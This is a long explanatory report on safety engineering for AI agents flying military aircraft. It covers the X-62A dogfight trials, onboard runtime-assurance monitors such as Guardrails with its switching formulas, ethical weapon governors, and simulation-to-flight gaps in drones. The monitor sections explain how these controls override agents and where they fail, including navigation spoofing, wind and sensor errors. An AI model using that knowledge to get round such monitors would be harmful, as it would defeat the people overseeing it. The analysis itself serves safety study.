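Kohler reports that during the dogfights the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disconnects the agent. A speaker in DARPA's video on the flights added that there were no violations of the training rules. This is good evidence that the arrangement as a whole was safe. It is weaker evidence that the agents were safe on their own, because the automatic safety trips may have taken over before a pilot needed to, and officials have not disclosed how often the trips acted.

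Officials would not reveal who won, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense. Hefron said that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the testing. He has a point about safety, since an agent can lose every fight and still fly within the rules. But the agents were trained to win, and without the score nobody outside the programme can compare how well they fought in simulation and in the air. Shield AI's co-founder, Brandon Tseng, told The War Zone that its fighter agent wins 99.9 per cent of engagements. He didn't say where those engagements took place, but an agent that has lost even once needs at least 1,000 fights to reach that rate, so the figure must rest mostly or entirely on simulation.

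ACE flights continued in 2024, and on 2 May Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while agents flew it against a crewed F-16. APL had been running tests since April to prepare for the flight.

### The agent that closed too fast

Few of the corrections made between flights are public, and the best-documented one comes from Shield AI's account of its own work. On early test flights, pilots noticed that the agent closed too aggressively on its target for a gun shot, which made the engagements difficult to fly in a real aircraft. They suggested a rule of thumb they use themselves, which limits closing speed according to the distance to the target. Engineers built the limit into the agent's training, and Shield AI says precision and safety improved in the next tests.

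The company does not give the rule, but a simple version shows how one could work. Suppose the closing speed v, in feet per second, may never exceed a tenth of the distance R in feet:

v ≤ R / 10.

The agent may close at up to 300 feet per second (about 180 knots) at 3,000 feet, but only up to 100 feet per second at 1,000 feet. An agent that flies exactly at this limit takes 11 seconds to get from 3,000 feet to 1,000, compared with 6.7 seconds if it maintains its initial closing speed. This gives it longer to aim and keeps it ten seconds from a collision at its current closing speed. In training, engineers could subtract points whenever the agent exceeds the limit, or they could prevent it from doing so. Shield AI describes the change as a constraint, which could mean either.

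It is unclear what was wrong with the simulator. Shield AI cites the episode as an example of simulation and flight not matching "one-to-one", so perhaps the real aircraft slowed or turned differently. Alternatively, the agent may have flown just as it had in simulation, where the other aircraft had no human pilot to object. A more accurate flight model would fix the first problem but not the second, which comes from a missing requirement.

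The claim of improvement also warrants some caution, because Shield AI published it to promote its product and gave no measurements. The team was changing other software at the same time, so the new limit may account for only part of any improvement.

### Measuring pilots' trust in L-29 jets

ACE also tried to measure whether pilots trust an agent, using L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa. A test pilot sat in the back and managed a wider battle while the aircraft dogfought. Cockpit sensors recorded the pilot's physical responses, which might show, for example, tension while the agent was supposed to be in charge. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021), the software company SoarTech developed the method for measuring trust and tested a display meant to show the pilot how trustworthy the AI was.

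In the L-29, a safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls according to the AI's decisions, so it seemed to the pilot in the back that the AI was flying. This let researchers study trust before any agent was fit to fly a jet. But the safety pilot may have smoothed out some of the behaviour that would have worried the pilot in the back.

DARPA wanted both to calibrate pilots' trust in the agent and to increase it, and these goals can conflict. Calibration means matching trust to what the agent can do, so it should lower trust in a weak agent. A calm pilot is a good result only if the pilot's trust is justified. Body sensors cannot establish that, so researchers have to compare the sensor readings with the agent's record in the same situations. The Test Pilot School held a larger trust trial in simulators in January 2023, and DARPA planned follow-up flights in the X-62A for later that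 year.

### What carries over when the software changes

The Air Force counts more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights, or about 4,800 per flight. APL's account suggests that not all of these were in the agents, since it lists changes to the control laws, the test points and the aircraft's own software for each flight test. Shield AI told The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024) that the team also refined up to 8 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in each agent's network in a single four-week period. Developers retrained agents daily, as The Washington Times (2024) reports, and engineers could load a new one from a laptop beside the aircraft.

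Several developers' agents shared the 21 flights and changed almost every day, so most versions probably flew only once or twice. The clean safety record therefore reflects the team, its procedures and the limits placed on the agents more than it reflects any one agent.

Retraining a network can alter its behaviour anywhere, whereas an engineer who changes one function in ordinary software can usually trace which others depend on it and retest those. An agent retrained to close on an opponent more slowly might also defend differently. Developers can check for this by running each new version through all the simulated tests again and by repeating the same few manoeuvres in every flight. Neither check fully replaces flying the new version, because the simulator may have the same gap that made the change necessary.

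Flights of an earlier version of the agent are still evidence that commands reach the aircraft on time and that the flight model is accurate in the conditions flown, as long as those parts haven't changed. Freezing the software early would have meant flying with known faults. But to put one of these agents into service, an air force would have to freeze a version at some point and then gather evidence on that version alone.

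### No route to certification

Aviation authorities normally require the makers of flight-critical software to trace every requirement to the code that meets it, and to test that code, before the software is certified. This is very hard with a neural network, because its behaviour depends on millions of parameters and no single one keeps the aircraft above 10,000 feet. In April 2024 Colonel James Valpiani, the Test Pilot School's commandant, said that neither civil nor military authorities yet had a route for certifying learned software that controls an aircraft's flight, because such software is hard to understand and verify.

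The X-62A could fly without one because its approval did not depend on the agent behaving correctly. Kohler writes that the high risk of machine learning and the lack of independent control had kept it out of flight-critical systems. On the X-62A, the safety pilot and the safety trips provided that control. Valpiani said the team had "created a pathway for others to follow", but that pathway leads to more test flights with a pilot on board, and an uncrewed aircraft in service would not have that safeguard.

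Civil regulators had begun to study neural networks for aircraft. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes a 2020 study, part of European and American work with the Swiss company Daedalean, which found neural networks technically feasible in safety-critical avionics. In March 2021, US Federal Aviation Administration staff were on board while a Daedalean network guided 18 approaches to runways in Florida, including some it had not trained on. A runway approach is an easier case than a dogfight because testers can check the network's answer against the runway's known position, while a dogfight often has no single correct move.

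Shield AI favours certifying the aircraft separately from its AI pilot. It told The Aviationist that this is possible because its software only manoeuvres the aircraft and uses its weapons, working from information that the aircraft's own systems provide. Manufacturers could then update the agent without recertifying the whole aircraft. Someone would still have to decide how much evidence each new agent needs, and it would need more if the aircraft's own limits could prevent fewer of its mistakes.

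## Onboard limits that let an unproven agent fly

Runtime assurance is one reason the X-62A could fly agents that nobody could certify. It puts a monitor between the agent and the aircraft. The monitor passes on the agent's commands while the aircraft is safe, and alters or replaces them when the aircraft is about to become unsafe. Engineers have to verify the monitor and its recovery manoeuvre, which are much simpler than the agent.

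The monitor works the same way whatever produces the commands. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that checking the monitor therefore gets no harder as the agent grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the check when the agent changes. This suits a programme that loads new software between flights. They also caution that runtime assurance should supplement engineers' confidence in the agent, not replace it. An agent that keeps running into its limits will achieve little, and each intervention is another chance for the monitor to fail.

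### The X-62A's safety trips

The safety trips date from the late 1990s, long before anyone put a learned agent on the aircraft. They monitor more than 200 limits, and a trip steadies the aircraft while handing control to the safety pilot, according to The Air Current, an aviation news site. The Air Force left the trips unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft in 2022.

The agent's computers are independent of the F-16's own flight controls, so once a limit trips, the jet handles like an ordinary F-16. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out* (2023) reports that the Test Pilot School flew the upgraded aircraft that autumn, before any agent took over, to check that the original controls still worked.

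Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, was a safety pilot for ACE. He called the agents "completely unproven robots", yet he told The Air Current that every flight test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. He admitted that it can be disconcerting when a limit trips, because for a moment things still seem to be getting worse.

Gray's judgement covers the trips, the ordinary controls and the safety pilot together, and is little guide to the agents themselves. It depends heavily on the safety pilot, and in late 2022 only three people were qualified for that role. An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot on board, so the recovery manoeuvre has to restore safe flight by itself. The Air Force says that an agent-flown XQ-58A drone "proved out a multi-layer safety framework" in July 2023, but the announcement, Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully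 pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*, does not describe the layers.

### A recovery that needs no pilot

F-16s have carried an automatic recovery system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn of nearly 9g (nine times the force of gravity). His F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

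Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5g. It compares this path with a stored terrain map, adding a safety buffer, and starts the manoeuvre when the two meet. It gives control back once the aircraft will clear the ground.

The system has to look ahead because an aircraft can still be above the ground when it is too late to avoid a crash. In a 45-degree dive at 400 knots, an aircraft loses about 1,000 feet while levelling out at 5g, and more while rolling upright and building up the pull. At 500 feet, that manoeuvre can no longer prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no limit now, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which a given controller can keep the aircraft within its limits indefinitely.

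Flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these F-16 crashes. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, so their figures aren't independent, although the Air Force released video of a 2016 recovery.

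The designers of the automatic pull-up system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they were no longer comfortable. Engineers concluded from the results that an automatic pull-up would not be a nuisance if it came with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The system also stays inactive if equipment it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground.

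Engineers don't have to persuade an agent to leave the system on, so they could choose wider margins for an agent than for a human pilot. However, wider margins would prevent an agent trained to fly close to the limits from using some of the manoeuvres it had learned.

### Switching and blending

The safety trips and Auto GCAS are both hard switches, meaning the pilot or agent has full control until the system takes over completely. A switch is fairly easy to verify. But if it returns control as soon as the aircraft is back inside the limit, the agent may push the aircraft straight out again, and the two controllers can then alternate rapidly. This is called chatter, and it wears out the actuators. Auto GCAS avoids it by completing its recovery before returning control. A hard switch also interrupts whatever the agent was doing, which is a drawback in a dogfight, where the best turn is often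 close to a limit.

Onboard limits can also take control from the agent gradually. One method calculates, many times a second, the safe command closest to the one the agent requested. Guardrails, which flew on the X-62A in September 2024, instead uses a weighted average of the requested command and a safe one, which takes less computing.

### How Guardrails decides when to act

Guardrails needs a model of how the aircraft moves, a safety function and a backup manoeuvre. The safety function, h, turns the aircraft's state x (its position, height, attitude and so on) into a number that is zero or more inside the limits and negative outside them. For an aircraft at height H with a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700, the two functions are

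h_floor = H − 18,700 and h_ceiling = 22,700 − H.

Guardrails uses the smaller value. At 21,000 feet these are 2,300 and 1,700, so h is 1,700.

The backup manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant height, which takes the aircraft away from an airspace boundary without sending it through the floor or the ceiling. Guardrails simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state. Let φ(t, x) be the predicted state t seconds into the turn, and let T be the time allowed to complete it. The margin m is then

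m(x) = the smaller of: the lowest value of h(φ(t, x)) for t from 0 to T; and h_b(φ(T, x)).

The function h_b is zero or more only if the aircraft has completed the turn by time T and so reached a condition that it can maintain safely. The safe set is

S = { x : m(x) ≥ 0 }.

The aircraft is in S if it could start the turn now and finish it in time without breaking any limit. A steep dive towards the floor shows why m matters more than h. If the aircraft is 800 feet above the floor but would lose 1,000 feet while levelling out, m is −200 and Guardrails should have acted earlier.

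The parameter λ (lambda) sets how much control Guardrails takes:

actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β · max(0, m)).

The constant β determines how sharply λ rises as the margin shrinks. If β were 0.002 per foot, λ would be about 0.02 at a margin of 2,000 feet, 0.5 at 350 feet and 1 at the edge of S. At the edge, the pilot's command has no effect and the aircraft flies the backup manoeuvre, which by the definition of S keeps it inside. The proof places almost no conditions on the pilot's commands, so in principle it also holds for a learned agent.

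### Pushing at the floor and the ceiling

In the altitude test, the pilot started just below 21,000 feet and tried to climb through the 22,700-foot ceiling. Guardrails reduced the pull he commanded, and the aircraft stayed below the limit. About 100 seconds into the test, he lowered the nose, and λ fell quickly to zero because nothing restricted flight away from the ceiling. He then tried to push through the 18,700-foot floor. The aircraft stayed above it but bobbed gently as λ rose and fell. He pulled away just before the 300-second mark. λ stayed below 1 throughout, so the pilot always had some control.

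The designers could have reduced the bobbing by making λ rise more sharply, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limit. Guardrails also began to act well above the floor. Such a wide margin would keep an agent out of useful airspace, and engineers would have to decide how much to narrow it.

The pilots flew the 14 test points over five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. Some tests added a geofence, a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross. In one, the pilot flew straight at the geofence and Guardrails banked the aircraft until it was flying alongside it. For the next 25 seconds he tried to roll towards the boundary, but the aircraft hardly responded. The hardest tests combined a geofence, a floor and a load-factor limit, which caps the g-force on the aircraft and the people in it. In one, the pilot pulled up hard at the floor, and Guardrails let the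 aircraft climb but held its commands to 4g.

The aircraft overshot its load-factor limits of 0.2g and 4g by fractions of a g, because Guardrails capped the command but the real control system responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) claims a 100 per cent success rate on the test points, so its standard of success allows for these small breaches. The paper suggests setting the cap slightly lower or using a better model. Its lead author heads 3Laws, which develops such safety software, but the paper does report the overshoots and the bobbing.

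A human trying to break the limits tests them hard in one respect, because he knows where they are and pushes against them on purpose. But none of these tests included a learned agent, which can change its commands many times a second. If the agent trained without Guardrails, it has never flown an aircraft that only partly follows its commands, and it might respond by pulling harder or lose its aim whenever λ rises. Training it with Guardrails in the simulator should help, although the agent might then learn to rely on Guardrails to stop it.

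The closest evidence involving a neural network comes from simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a detailed simulation of the X-62A in which a network flew the aircraft towards another one and a safety filter steered it away. The filter used a much simpler model of flight than the simulation did.

### What the guarantee depends on

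The proof applies to the modelled aircraft, and the real one will differ from it. Guardrails models the aircraft as a single point in still air. An aircraft flying straight at a boundary at 400 knots needs 19 seconds to turn parallel to it in a level turn with a 60-degree bank. In that time, a 50-knot wind blowing toward the boundary would carry the aircraft about 1,600 feet closer than the model predicts. Guardrails keeps recalculating from the measured position, but each new prediction also omits the wind. The model also assumes a fixed airspeed, although the X-62A lost speed rapidly in some tests. Engineers can plan for a range of winds and speeds, but this requires a wider margin. The September flights suggest that the simple model was good enough for the conditions on those days.

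The limits depend just as much on the sensors. If the navigation system is wrong by two miles, Guardrails will protect a boundary two miles from the real one. An enemy may try to cause this error by jamming or faking navigation signals, so a military aircraft needs independent ways to check its position.

The guarantee also covers only the limits someone chose to include. The September tests had no limit on distance from other aircraft, which the paper leaves for future work. That limit is harder to enforce in combat than a floor, because the margin depends on what another pilot does next. Limits can conflict too. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so it might cross a geofence to avoid hitting the ground. That may be the right choice over a test range but could have serious consequences near a border, and engineers have to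 decide before the flight.

### Can a limit say "this is a lawful target"?

To limit an agent's use of weapons in the same way, engineers would need a function that is zero or more only when the target is lawful. This is easier than limiting flight in one respect, because the backup manoeuvre is to hold fire, which the agent can do at any moment before release without a model of the aircraft.

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that intelligent robots could behave more ethically in battle than humans do now. Soldiers under stress sometimes kill people they should have spared. Arkin proposes a safeguard called the ethical governor, which sits between the robot's decision to attack and its weapons and blocks any attack that breaks a stored rule. In one simulated test, a drone found enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery for a funeral. The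 governor blocked the attack because a rule forbade strikes near cultural landmarks.

Many of the checks an attacker must make can take this form. A computer can calculate whether a target is inside an assigned area, how far it is from a known hospital and whether a commander has sent a valid order. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) adds that such a system can report which rule stopped an attack, which would help investigators. Some military targets have distinctive signatures, such as the signals of an air-defence radar. If the governor is judged against the conduct of real soldiers, it doesn't have to be perfect. Even *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which opposes the idea, accepts that such robots might one day be statistically "better" soldiers.

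Its main objection is that the governor has to classify the situation correctly before it can apply any rule. In the cemetery test, the governor's input already identified the people as enemy soldiers. On a real aircraft, that identification would probably come from another learned system, which is as hard to verify as the agent. Runtime assurance works because the monitor is simpler and better understood than the system it monitors, which would not be true of a governor that depends on a learned classifier.

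A confidence threshold helps less than one might expect, because when hostile vehicles are rare, many of those labelled hostile can be civilian. Suppose a recognition system correctly labels 99 per cent of hostile vehicles and 99 per cent of civilian ones. If one vehicle in a hundred is hostile, half of those it labels hostile will be civilian. An altimeter does not have this problem, because its accuracy does not depend on how many aircraft are flying too low.

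Proportionality, which requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, is even harder. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* concludes that no known ethical governor could make that judgment. Arkin's prototype used a table that set the acceptable level of damage for each of five levels of military importance. In another simulated test, it chose a drop point for a bomb that spared a hospital and an apartment building but not the people in a nearby taxi. The program followed its table correctly, but whether the strike was acceptable depended on the numbers in the table, which were hypothetical.

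*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) constructs situations in which an autonomous weapon provably cannot meet the standards claimed for it, including one where its orders contradict each other. This rules out a guarantee that covers every case. The result is a weaker argument for preferring human soldiers, because they cannot satisfy contradictory orders either.

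An onboard limit probably cannot guarantee that an attack is lawful, but it can enforce conditions that a lawful attack has to meet. For example, it can keep a weapon locked unless the target is inside an agreed area and a commander has approved that target in the past few minutes. The lock would not stop an attack that a commander had approved by mistake.

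## A small interceptor drone: what differed between simulator and flight

DARPA has not described how the X-62A's flights differed from its simulations, and military programmes rarely publish their failures. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) gives a more open account. The researchers trained an agent to chase other drones with a propeller aircraft that has a 1.7-metre wingspan, then flew it over a Dutch airfield. They intend such interceptors as a cheap defence against attack drones like the Shahed. Delft University of Technology and the company Dremian funded the work, and Dremian also supplied the software for spotting targets.

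### How the agent trained

The interceptor has one fixed camera in its nose. Detection software draws a box around anything it classifies as a drone. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, then uses the boxes to estimate the target's position and motion. The policy combines this estimate with the aircraft's speed and attitude, and sets the throttle and control surfaces about 50 times a second. It bypasses the ordinary autopilot, so the simulator had to model the details of flight as well as the chase.

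One camera cannot measure distance directly, so the filter works it out from the target's apparent size:

distance = f × W / w,

where W is the target's assumed wingspan, w is the width of the box in pixels, and f is a property of the camera, here about 1,108. At 100 metres a 1.7-metre wingspan covers only 19 pixels, and an error of two pixels changes the estimate by about 10 metres.

The team recorded three flights and fitted the simulator's flight model to them. The fit was rough, scoring just under 0.8 for lift and just over 0.1 for side force on a scale where 1 is perfect. The team judged this good enough because the aircraft's simulated properties would vary during training anyway. The simulated camera misplaced the box around the target, lost the target for stretches and reported it late.

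Training had ten stages. The first target was close and almost stationary, and later ones accelerated while the wind strengthened and the camera got worse. The agent moved up whenever it intercepted 75 per cent of its targets, and it reached the ninth stage. The team trained more than 120 policies, but the paper discusses only the one that intercepted targets in flight, so its results are a poor guide to how often this kind of training works.

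### A virtual target in a real sky

The first flights against a real aircraft went badly, and the team could not tell why. The detection software struggled to pick out a drone from behind, because from that angle it looks like a thin line against a cluttered background. But the policy might also have flown badly even with good information from the detector, and either problem could cause the same kind of miss.

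The team therefore replaced the real target with a virtual one. A program calculated where a drone at chosen coordinates would appear in the interceptor's camera image and sent the bounding box to the same filter and policy as before. The interceptor itself still flew in real air. Because the program never failed to detect the target or reported a false one, any remaining failure had to come from the filter, the policy, the data reaching them or the aircraft. Success would suggest that perception had caused at least some of the earlier misses.

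| Target | Engagements | Interceptions | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 (83 per cent) | The interceptor turned away about 70 metres from the target |
| Virtual, moving at 8 metres per second | 8 | 4 (50 per cent) | Two near misses, two aborted |
| Real, with a pilot trying to evade | 6 | 3 (50 per cent) | One chase of the wrong object, two other failures |

In two of the five successes against the stationary target, the pilot switched the agent off just before the end, and the aircraft carried on through the target. In the one failure, the policy reduced the throttle, as it did in simulation when it had lost its target. The team could not confirm that it had lost the target in this flight because they had not logged the filter's estimates.

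A run counted as an interception if the drone passed within three metres of the moving target, the same standard as in training. The best pass came within 0.3 metres, but that distance comes from the aircraft's own estimate of its position, which could be off by more than 0.3 metres. The near misses were at 5.6 and 7.3 metres. In the aborted runs the interceptor steered away, probably because the filter had produced an unreasonable distance. Using a virtual target removed the camera software from the test but not the filter, so these runs didn't completely separate control from perception.

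The real target was a second aircraft of the same type. In all three interceptions the pilots took over to prevent a collision. Van Hamersveld and colleagues estimate from the video that the closest distances were 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres, all outside the three-metre standard. The last two passes were probably closer than estimated, because the interceptor then flew under the target. The exact distances are unknown because the target's log became corrupted 17 seconds after launch. These flights show that the agent could find and follow an evading aircraft, but not that it could reliably come within three metres of one.

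### Where the simulator and the flights parted

The largest known error in the simulator was in its model of the vehicle's dynamics, which the team discovered only after the flights. The program had mixed accelerations measured relative to the ground with others measured relative to the aircraft, which made turning about twice as hard as in reality. Van Hamersveld and colleagues see the policy's success despite this error as a sign of robustness. It is also a warning, because three series of flights did not reveal a twofold error. Comparing how fast the real and simulated aircraft turned on the same command would have been a more direct check. The direction of the error may also have been lucky, since the real aircraft turned more easily than the policy expected, and one that turned half as well as expected might have missed far more often.

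Delay was another cause. The policy received new data 40 to 50 times a second in training, but only 10 to 20 times a second in earlier flights. An aircraft rolling at 115 degrees a second turns more than 11 degrees between updates at 10 updates a second, compared with about 2 degrees at 50, so the policy would have been correcting an attitude that the aircraft had already left. The team names matching the two rates as one of its key insights, but reports no flights that changed only the rate, so it's unclear how many of the early failures this explains.

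The simulated camera could lose its target, but it never produced a false detection. In the first engagement with the real aircraft, the detection software locked onto a bird or another aircraft, and the operators also took it for the target. The agent chased it and was still flying steadily after 3.7 seconds without a detection. It had learned in training to persist when the target disappeared from view, which is useful only when it is chasing the right object.

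Opponents in the simulator were also easier to predict. Each was a moving point with a steady acceleration, while the real target had a pilot who could change direction at will. Performance can fall even when an opponent is just faster than those in training. In simulated tests against a target flying straight at 20 metres per second, faster than most it had trained on, the agent intercepted it 70 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for a conventional controller that kept the nose pointed at the target.

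Other problems came from situations missing from the training. A simulated episode ended as soon as the interceptor reached its target, so training never covered what came next. In flight, the interceptor passed the virtual target, lost sight of it and turned sharply to find it again. That turn matters little for an interceptor that destroys itself, but could be dangerous in a test with another aircraft nearby.

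An earlier version of the agent also received the time since the engagement began as an input. In flight, the agent ran continuously while a pilot switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so this value rose far beyond any in training and the agent behaved unpredictably. The team removed that input.

### Fitting the simulator to flight data

Engineers can correct a simulator with measurements from the real vehicle. The best-known example is Swift, a racing drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*).

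Swift's first policy trained in simulation for 50 minutes. The team then flew it for about 50 seconds in total, while cameras around the track measured its exact position. Comparing these measurements with the simulator's predictions and the drone's own estimates gave two sets of errors. Errors in the drone's estimate of its position varied from run to run, so the team added random errors with the same pattern to the simulator. Errors in its motion mostly repeated under the same conditions, so the team corrected them directly:

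simulated acceleration = acceleration from the physics model + correction.

The correction came from the five recorded moments most similar to the current one. The policy then trained in the corrected simulator for an additional one-fifth of its original training time.

The method requires few resources, but its corrections apply only to conditions like those the team recorded. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift could fail if the lighting changed how the track looked. The method also needed the cameras around the track, which air forces will not have on a battlefield.

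A later racing drone, MonoRace, did not need those cameras. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drone's own camera shifted on its flexible mount after crashes and repairs. To correct for this, the team flew a lap, calculated where the gates should have appeared in the images, and adjusted the assumed camera angle until the predicted and recorded gates overlapped best. This works because the gates have a known size and, unlike an enemy aircraft, stay in place.

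### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation takes the opposite approach. Engineers accept that they don't know the vehicle's exact properties, and change them from one training episode to the next. With 30 per cent variation, a three-kilogram aircraft might weigh anything from 2.1 to 3.9 kilograms, with different drag and control delays each time. If ξ stands for one such set of properties, training seeks the policy with the highest

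average over ξ of E[total reward | ξ].

The resulting policy has to do reasonably well on many slightly different aircraft, in the hope that the real one resembles some of them.

MonoRace relied heavily on randomisation, varying many of the simulated drone's properties by 40 or 50 per cent. On the real drone's fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes differed from the basic model by more than 30 per cent, yet the drone stayed stable. Real lap times were close to the simulated ones, but simulated crash rates were less accurate. Bahnam and colleagues explain that the simulator did not accurately model the errors in estimated position that sometimes caused real crashes. Randomisation can only vary what the simulator contains, so varying weight or drag would not have prepared the interceptor for a bird.

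Randomisation also makes agents cautious, because a manoeuvre that suits one aircraft may fail on another. MonoRace's most reliable policy completed 88 per cent of its 43 flights, but its best time was about 23 seconds, compared with 16.56 seconds for the fastest policy on the same course. The two policies also trained with different rewards and safety margins, so randomisation probably accounts for only part of the difference.

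Engineers can reduce this drawback by having the agent estimate its aircraft's condition in flight. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) report that their racing drone estimates its maximum motor speed as the battery drains and adjusts its path to suit.

Researchers disagree about how much randomisation can achieve. In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulated tests, a randomised policy could not finish a lap once the physics or sensor errors changed, while Swift's method finished in every setting. They admit that the comparison was not entirely fair, because only Swift had flight data. MonoRace's success on a real track suggests that how well randomisation works depends a good deal on which properties engineers vary, and how widely.

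### Retraining on flight logs

Correcting the simulator helps only after the policy is retrained in it. Swift's team found that most of the benefit came from the first round of flights and retraining, and the policy hardly changed after a second. This keeps the amount of retraining manageable, but it also means that more laps of the same track add little. Nor can the agent learn from flight logs about an opponent it never met.

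Once its policy had intercepted the stationary virtual target, the interceptor team stopped developing other policies so that all 20 engagements would test the same agent. ACE's developers retrained almost daily, so they gathered much less evidence on any one version. But not retraining meant the interceptor team had to keep a policy that had trained with the turning error, even after discovering the error.

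### From Swift to MonoRace

MonoRace has since surpassed Swift. In April 2025 it won a competition in Abu Dhabi with one forward-facing camera, motion sensors and no outside measurement of its position, and beat three human world champions in a knockout. The organisers recorded no finishing time for any of those three opponents, or for either side in the final, but MonoRace finished its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, and the best human time in the knockout was 19.14 seconds. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that the policy trained in a fast simulator that modelled only physics. Separate software interpreted the camera images, so the simulator didn't have to generate them.

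A human pilot, MinChan Kim, still narrowly won the human-against-AI final in January 2026, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* reports that the score was four wins each until the AI drone, from the team TII Racing, hit a gate and could not recover. A researcher on the losing team said that unfamiliar lighting can affect the drone's camera, and that turbulence from a nearby drone can make it lose control. Swift had the same weaknesses with lighting and crashes. Verraest and colleagues add that champion-level systems remain highly specific to racing, where the gates stay still and their positions are known in advance.

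### What the X-62A left out

The interceptor had to find its target with a camera, whereas the X-62A's agents received their opponent's position directly during ACE. Search, the Air Force test pilot, argued in 2025 that the X-62A's work lacked real sensors, contested conditions and uncooperative opponents. In contested conditions, an enemy interferes with the information an aircraft relies on. Without satellite navigation, for example, an aircraft's estimate of its position may drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. Radar warning receivers can show threats that don't exist, and infrared cameras can lose a target that barely stands out against the sky.

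Search presents Tunnel, an open training environment with fewer than 300 lines of code. An agent flies a simulated F-16 through a passage 1.5 nautical miles long and four wingspans wide, using simulated distance measurements to avoid the walls. Users can change the sensors, task or reward in days, whereas learning to customise a full air-combat simulator may take months.

In a more warlike version, which Search built in under a week, the aircraft has no satellite navigation and carries an outdated map of enemy missile sites. A conventional autopilot reached the goal reliably when the map was right, but sometimes flew into a missile's range when the map was wrong and the aircraft's sensors missed the change.

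Search's own learning agents did less well. Those trained by reinforcement learning sometimes reached the end of the basic tunnel, but never reliably, while an agent that imitated an autopilot succeeded. Search concludes that designers should choose the simplest reliable method for the task.

Tunnel makes it easy to add situations that training would otherwise leave out, such as a missile site missing from the map. It is much less useful for measuring the simulation-to-reality gap, because its sensors are simple range finders and its missile sites can only switch on or off. Search proposes it as a quick way to compare hundreds of designs before moving the best ones to more detailed simulators. Developers would still have to check those simulators against the aircraft's real sensors.

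## Missile evasion and live-sensor intercepts on the X-62A

When Search criticised the X-62A's agents in 2025 for lacking real sensors, the US Air Force Test Pilot School was already preparing its next agents for the aircraft. It worked on two short projects with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's experimental aircraft division. In Have Remy, which flew in autumn 2025, agents steered the X-62A away from simulated missiles. In HAVE HEAT, which flew in April 2026, they steered it towards a real jet that an infrared sensor was tracking.

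### Training agents to evade a missile

Have Remy, a project for the school's graduating students, was named after the rat in the film *Ratatouille* who cooks by controlling a chef's movements. The most detailed account comes from interviews in Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, with Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot; First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer; and Matthew Beard, a manager at Lockheed Martin.

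Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents and trained them in simulations with domain randomisation. It kept the simulations simple, which made training fast. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) claims billions of simulated missions in hours. Even one billion missions in 12 hours would be about 23,000 a second. If each lasted 30 seconds, that would need the equivalent of nearly 7,000 copies of Sun and Tan's program. According to Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, Skunk Works reached this speed by moving training from ordinary processors to graphics processors, which can run many simple simulations side by side.

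The best agents moved to a medium-fidelity simulation and then a high-fidelity one, where students sat in the cockpit and watched them perform the manoeuvres planned for the real flights. The team had already dropped the agents that scored badly in the first simulation, so the later simulations couldn't identify any of those that would have flown well. At least five agents reached the aircraft.

### Six flights against a simulated missile

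The team made about half a dozen flights over Edwards Air Force Base in California. Two people took off in the X-62A, chose a scenario and an agent on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent flew the aircraft until it had dodged the simulated missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took over and either landed or set up another run.

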